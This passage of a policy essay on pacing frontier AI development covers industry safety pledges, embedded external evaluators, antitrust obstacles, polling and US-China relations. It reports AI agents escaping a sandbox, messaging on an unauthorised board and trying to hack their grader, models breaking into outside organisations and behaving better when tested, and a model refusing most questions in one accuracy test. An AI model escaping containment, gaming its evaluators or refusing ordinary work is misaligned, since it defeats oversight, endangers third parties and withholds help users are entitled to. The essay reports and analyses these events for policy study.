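In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. Amazon and Meta joined later, and in 2025 members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. A company gives up little by sharing this information, since a warning about an attack does not help a competitor build a better model.

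The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 were potentially more demanding. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them high.

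In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. The models were already on sale, and neither company had to delay a release.

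*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was about half the possible points, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. The company may have had good security and chosen not to describe it.

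### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic had promised more than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

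This is a reasonable policy for a company in a trust dilemma that expects its rivals to carry on. But if every company adopts it, each can wait for another to stop first. The condition about a lead would also rarely apply, since the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### The summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face took place in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of hacking skills when they escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to break into the system grading them.

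OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent escaped a sandbox again, and OpenAI paused training a second time. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

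These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money. They suggest that frontier developers can stop quickly once something has visibly gone wrong, but they do not show that rivals will hold back for each other's sake. A company whose agents attack strangers has its own reasons to stop. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

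### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down before the next accident. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. A letter from AI company employees has a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm might take over much of the internet.

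Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could now use the extra time well. He believes even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

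1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

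Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It could do so without worrying much about its competitors, because letting in evaluators does not require a company to train more slowly. The second step would require a greater sacrifice, and Amodei did not offer to have Anthropic take it alone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day, and Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

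The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not specify how evaluators should work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have had some influence, since OpenAI cited it when later admitting evaluators.

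### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents showed. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result.

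On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's closest equivalent, a four-month pilot with six people from Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more of the pilot's terms and notes that Apollo did not say when the work would begin.

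| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards |
| Access to systems | Most internal tools that Anthropic's risk assessors use | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to agreed questions, for agreed models and periods |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI chooses which employees may talk, though Apollo can suggest names |
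| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Material that is impractical to provide, risky for security or commercially secret, but not material that is merely unflattering |
| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow, pre-agreed categories of information | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence that it publishes with them |
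| Safeguard against censorship | METR can say publicly that Anthropic removed too much | Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work |

OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

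The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. The terms support this criticism, because an Apollo researcher who finds something alarming outside the agreed questions may have no right to follow it up, whereas an employee could ask a colleague.

The right to publish was harder to negotiate than the desks. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and by 8 October its position seemed to have changed. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve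 newer evaluators' reports. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

A company can influence a report without censoring it. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, initially investigated the Hugging Face incident for two days, then extended the work to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the confidential details OpenAI redacted, its comments had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident had affected how they drafted and edited the report. Even an honest evaluator will have this worry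 if it depends on voluntary invitations.

Money can create another conflict of interest. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. By contrast, Anthropic will pay its first announced evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which will work through its AI business Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would be fairly easy to adopt, because companies could pay a fixed levy into a common fund without giving up any secrets.

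These arrangements let some outsiders see whether a company does what it says, so they could provide the verification that a pacing agreement would need, at least between American companies. Neither arrangement lets an evaluator stop a training run.

### Amodei's second essay

At the end of November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation, proposing a law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He again opposed a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The table compares the five principles with what Anthropic says it already does.

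| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic says it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A company assesses risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, and discloses serious incidents | Published risk reports, some of them reviewed by METR |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block their training, internal use or release | Worked with outside testers such as SecureBio |
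| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives government or licensed private evaluators employee-like access | Admitted a team from METR |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model cannot help to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days | Begun a trial of a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that pass set capability thresholds without matching safety and security | Delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models |

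Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account that summarizes the principles in detail, says that Amodei prefers this last kind of rule to a cap on compute. The agency could act before a danger was imminent. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even if they comply with the new law.

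Anthropic's most expensive step was to postpone pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. Dozens of technical staff have already moved from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

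Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones. By that measure this is real restraint, and Anthropic undertook it nine months after refusing to promise anything similar unconditionally.

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the company announced the delay. This doesn't show that delaying for safety is profitable, because weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price. If the delay did cost Anthropic little, the company had what Askell et al. call low exposure, and a company with a smaller market share might lose more by delaying.

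Sceptics doubt that Anthropic chose to wait. One quoted by Hot Air thinks the company missed its schedule and called the delay moral restraint. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was deliberate, since the model would be late either way. METR might be able to tell if it can see the original plans and how Anthropic uses the extra weeks.

### How a speed limit would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each new model helps build the next, and building one takes 90 days, or 10 once AI does nearly all the research. The table shows how many generations a company could build in a year if it started work on the next model only after the waiting period.

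| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

With a 90-day cycle, Anthropic's 14-day trial makes only a modest difference. It would matter more if the cycle became very short, but a company could still produce a new generation about every three and a half weeks. The longer waits proposed for the law would prevent that, which is presumably why Amodei wants an agency to be able to extend them.

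The table exaggerates the effect, because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements too small to trigger it. Amodei would exempt safety research, but some of what researchers learn about controlling a model also helps make it more capable. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed periods are too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

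### Can one company lead the others?

Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will lead its rivals to adopt responsible practices, in what he calls a race to the top. For instance, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that candidates may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

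Embedded evaluation is the best recent example of such imitation. OpenAI followed within weeks, though on weaker terms. Slowing down has not spread as readily. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's first essay, yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

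Amodei accepts that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. If competitors hurry to match Anthropic's models, the company reduces the danger overall only if its good practices lower it by more than the hurry raises it, and nobody has measured either effect.

He wants a law because even one careless company could endanger the public, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Voluntary restraint could still help without that company. In a hypothetical example, six developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 26 per cent. If five of them cut their risk to 1 per cent and the sixth does nothing, the overall chance falls to about 10 per cent. A law that made the sixth cut its risk to 1 per cent too would reduce it to about 6 per cent. Partial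 cooperation could therefore be well worth having, provided that the sixth company does not take advantage of the others' caution to race ahead with a more dangerous system.

### When slowing down together is illegal

American antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agree to build fewer cars, buyers pay more, and courts treat the deal as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't consider whether it had good effects. Under the more lenient "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

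A court might see an agreement to train weaker models, or to release them later, as similar to the carmakers' deal. Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification would be unlikely to save such an agreement if a court saw it as a bare restriction on output. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself because it thought competition was dangerous.

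The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed it in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying customers nationwide. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

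To win, the subscribers would have to prove that an agreement existed. Companies may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately, or copy each other, and a post praising a rival's essay is not a contract. Google's string of releases also makes it harder to argue that everyone agreed to slow down. But the suit may discourage the conversations that pacing would require, since any private meeting about training schedules could become evidence.

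Companies and lawyers have suggested several ways round the problem:

- **Government mediation or a waiver.** Amodei asked the government to take part in discussions between companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.
- **Joint safety work.** Holland & Knight says that an agreement to invest together in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would look very different to a court from an agreement to slow down. An existing law gives some joint research partial protection.
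- **Common safety standards.** Companies could agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass certain tests before they develop it further. This is closer to an ordinary product standard, though it could still delay products.
- **A new exemption or regulation.** Congress could protect specified agreements, or simply require every company to meet the same rules.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. That is true for evaluators and most safety research, but a joint limit on training would require an exemption, or at least be legally risky without one. Regulation would avoid this problem, because companies do not conspire with each other by obeying the same law. Even the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Amodei's turn to legislation in November therefore makes legal sense.

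### A cartel, an unnecessary plan or a weak one?

Some critics think Amodei wants the government to protect Anthropic from competition. Hot Air argues that the evaluators come from the same small movement as Anthropic's founders, and that mandatory evaluation would therefore put the company's friends in charge of its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a less personal version of the charge in Freedom Bunker, saying that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and that Amodei has not explained who would control the regulator.

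Hot Air also reproduces a more specific complaint about draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, so the rules would apply to models trained with a hundredth as much compute. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. If the complaint is accurate, it undermines Amodei's assurance that the rules would apply entirely or disproportionately to the leading companies. Anthropic could easily answer the complaint by raising the threshold.

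Parts of the November essay are hard to explain as protectionism, since a company that wanted a monopoly would have little reason to let officials block its training runs or to remain fully liable. But Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says that Anthropic should be judged on its lobbying. He says the only federal bill it has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. In his fifth principle, Amodei calls for almost the opposite. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

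Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks the industry does not need to slow down together, because customers already reward safe products. In September he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Customers have good reason to avoid a model that deletes their files or leaks their data, but much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, and could have done so whether or not it was an OpenAI customer. Markets can therefore be expected to supply some kinds of safety but to neglect the protection of third parties, which matters most in a race.

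Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one by one because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a good objection to the testing and pacing principles, which depend on an agency setting the right thresholds. It applies less to the speed limit, which would give people more time to discover dangers the tests missed.

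Whether any of this becomes law depends partly on the president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 11, along with up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that many Republicans to support a strong AI bill. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as stopping the theft of model weights, protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and making companies report serious incidents to Congress.

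## Attitudes to rivalry and cooperation

Senators deciding whether to support such measures will want to know what voters think about AI and China. Developers' attitudes also matter to the race, since developers in most of the formal models take more risks the more they mind a rival's success.

### What Americans want

Pollsters have asked Americans about the rivalry in very different ways, and some of the pollsters have political leanings. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) come from non-partisan organisations. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* comes from a Democratic-leaning firm, while America's New Majority Project and the think tank American Compass are conservative.

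| Pollster | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to lead the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | The same for developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical) | 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
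| Change Research | 1,741 registered voters, February 2026 | Safety rules, or America's lead? | Voters consistently chose rules |
| America's New Majority Project | Americans, undated | Would the Chinese Communist Party comply with an agreement to limit AI? | 74% did not trust it to |
| American Compass | 1,000 people, May 2026 | Are Chinese companies separate from the army, or does the Party control both? | 70% said the Party controls both |

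The RAND and Pew surveys found similar support for the idea that America must win, but their headlines differ because they counted different answers as support. RAND described its result, in which 72 per cent chose 6 or more, as "a resounding yes". Pew's lower figure of 43 per cent excludes people who answered "somewhat important". Including them brings the total to 77 per cent.

Neither Pew nor RAND mentioned a trade-off. When Change Research asked voters to weigh safety rules against America's lead, they preferred the rules. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result, although the survey's sponsor was a campaign by artists and musicians who have their own reasons to want AI regulated. America's New Majority Project found that opinions on rapid AI development changed after it asked people to consider the threat of China taking the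 lead. All these answers can be sincere, because many people want both an American lead and safety rules and have never had to decide which matters more.

The 74 per cent who distrust the Chinese Communist Party may be wary of a treaty, but some might still support one that included inspections, which exist because rivals do not trust each other. American Compass gave people only two options, so they could not say that some Chinese companies have closer ties to the army than others.

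Attitudes also vary by party and age within the United States. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans consider American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. So do 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. If young people keep their views as they age, American opinion will become less competitive, but a single survey cannot show whether they will.

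A poll by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) came closer to measuring enmity, meaning how much worse people consider a rival's success than their own. Americans said they would view China overtaking the United States in power and influence negatively, but 62 per cent said it would not make their own lives worse. Much of the dislike may therefore be about national standing more than personal harm.

A pollster could ask a more exact question based on the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, winning with a risk *r* of disaster is worth 1 − *r*, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is a person's enmity toward the rival. Enmity is therefore the largest risk of disaster the person would accept in order to win rather than let the rival succeed safely. Asking for that number in Washington and Beijing would be more useful than asking again whether leadership is important.

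### China, other countries and AI researchers

Chinese people seem more optimistic about AI. SCMP's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* reports on a survey by University College London, which called Chinese attitudes "strikingly positive". The Star's *Where are China’s AI doomers?* (2026) describes similar optimism among Chinese policymakers. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless may see little need for a treaty, but may also see little reason to fear an American lead, and so may not want to race.

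In a 2024 survey that addressed cooperation more directly, about 61 per cent of students at elite Chinese universities thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and 26 per cent thought it would be safe regardless. This is encouraging because some of these students will go on to work in Chinese AI companies and ministries. But the Chinese government officially favours both AI and international cooperation, so students wary of contradicting it could have given the same answers.

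*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is based on a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. The survey covered military AI and trust in the major powers, but not slowing AI development. A survey of the same design on that subject would allow a proper comparison of American and Chinese opinion.

Recent evidence about AI researchers is scarcer. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, who disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though most wanted more emphasis on safety research. Their views may have changed since AI agents began attacking outside companies. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* still listed a survey of American and Chinese experts as future work, and predicted many contradictory answers but perhaps some unexpected agreement.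 It also notes that at the World Economic Forum in January, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

Surveys cannot show what anyone would do under pressure. Respondents give up nothing by choosing safety. The few officials who would make the decision are not a random sample of the public, and they would have secret intelligence and perhaps only hours to act on it. In one of RAND's crisis exercises, players' preferred approach to China depended on whom they blamed for a cyberattack, so a single report could influence officials' decision more than years of stable opinion.

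### How talk of a race might help to cause one

In 2018 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race was dangerous even if no race had begun. Such language makes the other side look like an enemy to beat and caution look like weakness, which could help start a race.

In a trust dilemma, this can happen without anyone wanting a race. Suppose two governments each need to be at least 83 per cent sure of the other's restraint, as in the earlier example, and each is 85 per cent sure. A minister in one country gives a speech about winning, perhaps only to get a bigger budget. The other government's confidence falls to 80 per cent, so it starts to hurry. The first government sees this and hurries too.

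The translation of a few words may have had some of this effect. In one English version of the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, China would become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Gabbott recounts in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an American audience that China had announced it would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, says that the plan meant *a* leading centre, not the only one. Although she had an obvious interest in making the plan sound harmless, her reading is the more literal one.

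Talk of an AI race can also be profitable. Gabbott reports that Schmidt urged the Pentagon to buy more AI while his venture capital firm invested in companies that won federal contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that some privacy rules for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that if there is a race, "it's between U.S. tech companies", and that fear of China is a convenient excuse for going too fast. In a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he questioned the evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence and warned that the story could become self-fulfilling.

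Direct evidence that messages change attitudes is limited. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey experiment in which Americans read different messages about an arms race with China. One said the United States should stay ahead, another warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a third appealed to the good of all humanity. Only the warning about war had much effect, reducing support for more spending on military AI. Many people supported both more spending and more cooperation, apparently seeing no conflict between the two.

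This result weakens the hope that appeals to a shared humanity will make people less nationalist, though one short message is a weak test of an outlook that people acquire over a lifetime. The result better supports explaining the dangers of a race, which also turned players towards cooperation in RAND's exercises.

*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a common threat. The letter acknowledges that the study concerned the public, not political leaders.

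Americans are also badly informed about who is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind. Americans made a similar mistake in the missile race of the 1950s, when they feared they were behind but were well ahead. However, the survey does not show that race talk caused the mistake, or that people who think China is ahead want to go faster. Race talk may also be a result of competition as well as a cause, since governments that already compete will naturally talk about it.

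### Misunderstanding and shared values

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three other researchers from Cambridge and Beijing argued in a 2020 paper that if much of the mistrust between China and the West comes from mistakes, correcting them should help. They acknowledge that the two sides disagree about important things, such as the relationship between the individual and the state, but they think misunderstandings damage trust more than people usually suppose.

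The Chinese government has banned more than 100 apps for misusing personal data, yet many people in the West assume that Chinese companies can do as they like with it. China's social credit system is a patchwork of separate schemes, but Western accounts often describe it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Chinese observers make mistakes too, for instance by treating the United States as typical of the whole West. The language barrier mostly affects Western researchers, few of whom read Chinese, while Chinese researchers usually read English.

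ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors also argue that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it. Western philosophers and Buddhists have very different ideas about the importance of the individual, but both can support human rights. Similarly, two governments could require the same safety test, one to protect individual freedom and the other to protect social order. Critics object that rules everyone can accept may be too vague to constrain anyone. Supporters reply that a rule with several independent justifications is harder to undermine than a rule with only one.

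They propose inexpensive remedies: careful translations of important documents in both directions, major conferences that move between continents, exchange programmes, and joint research on what people in different cultures hope for and fear from AI. These would have helped with the 2017 plan, but they also depend on researchers being able to travel. Gabbott notes that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but that such collaboration had declined as political tension grew.

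Studies of policy documents support the claim that values overlap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate agreement in several areas of risk and governance. AIxGEO, a project at Cambridge, analysed 1,041 policy documents issued over a decade by bodies such as the United Nations, NATO, the African Union and the G20. According to *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), the researchers expected these organisations to split along geopolitical lines but found them converging on the same aims, including accountable algorithms, data protection, help for workers, and AI for health and the climate.

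The organisations disagree about methods. To make AI decisions transparent, for example, APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, emphasises human officials who approve a system's use. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls such rules functionally equivalent and recommends that governments accept each other's methods if they offer the same protection.

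This could save years of negotiation, but Turbov probably overstates how equivalent the rules are. For example, a citizen who does not know that AI rejected their loan application cannot challenge the decision, however carefully an official approved the system. Turbov's article also does not explain how the researchers decided that two aims were the same. Most importantly, almost any government can support accountability and better healthcare, so agreement on these aims is little evidence that a country would give up a military advantage or delay a powerful model.

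A more specific kind of agreement may be emerging. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* reports that both South Korea's AI law and a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee single out systems at around 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California and New York also use. These governments have settled on nearly the same number despite their different political philosophies and incompatible laws. This is what ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors hoped for, although each government still decides what to do about models above the threshold.

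Official speeches are weaker evidence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects remarks by Chinese leaders and scholars, including a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI campaigns for a halt and looked for encouraging remarks, so the collection shows that Chinese officials can say such things in public, but not how many believe them or would act on them.

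### What Beijing objected to

Amodei's first essay on pacing is a test of how far misunderstanding explains the mistrust. In it, he called for cooperation with China but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad.

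Beijing responded within two days to an essay in which Anthropic's CEO called for curbing China's AI development. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In May, Guo had said that China and the United States needed to work together on AI, Zhu (2026) reported in China Daily.

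ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that an official Chinese newspaper objected to the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, to action against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers), and to stronger security against the theft of model weights. The newspaper's editorial accused Amodei of wanting to choke Chinese development first and negotiate afterwards. It also warned that excluding Chinese companies would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

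Some of this was a reaction to tone. The letter in The Straits Times argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it authoritarian and a grave danger, and Amodei could have used gentler language without giving anything up. But Global Times understood his proposals about chips, and a better translation would not have made them more welcome. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. The two countries' interests conflict here, and at least one of them would have to concede something to resolve it.

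Better security for AI model weights can meet objections because it serves two purposes. It makes everyone safer, including people in China, since terrorists and criminals could misuse a stolen model, and it also protects the American lead. Chinese officials cannot tell which purpose matters more to the Americans, and the Americans may not agree among themselves.

China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that foreign AI systems could quickly find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure, and accused foreign spies of using AI to collect data. His fears about American AI resemble American fears about Chinese AI. This similarity does not necessarily help cooperation, because fearing AI in hostile hands gives a government a reason to catch up. A government would have a reason to slow down if it feared losing control of AI.

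Public anger is also a poor guide to what governments will do. The first session of the new official dialogue took place later that month. The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* suggests that Beijing wanted an equal say in setting standards, so its criticism may have been partly an opening negotiating position.

### The American case for staying ahead

Many Americans who worry about AI safety still want a lead over China. Anthropic argues that democracies must be ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

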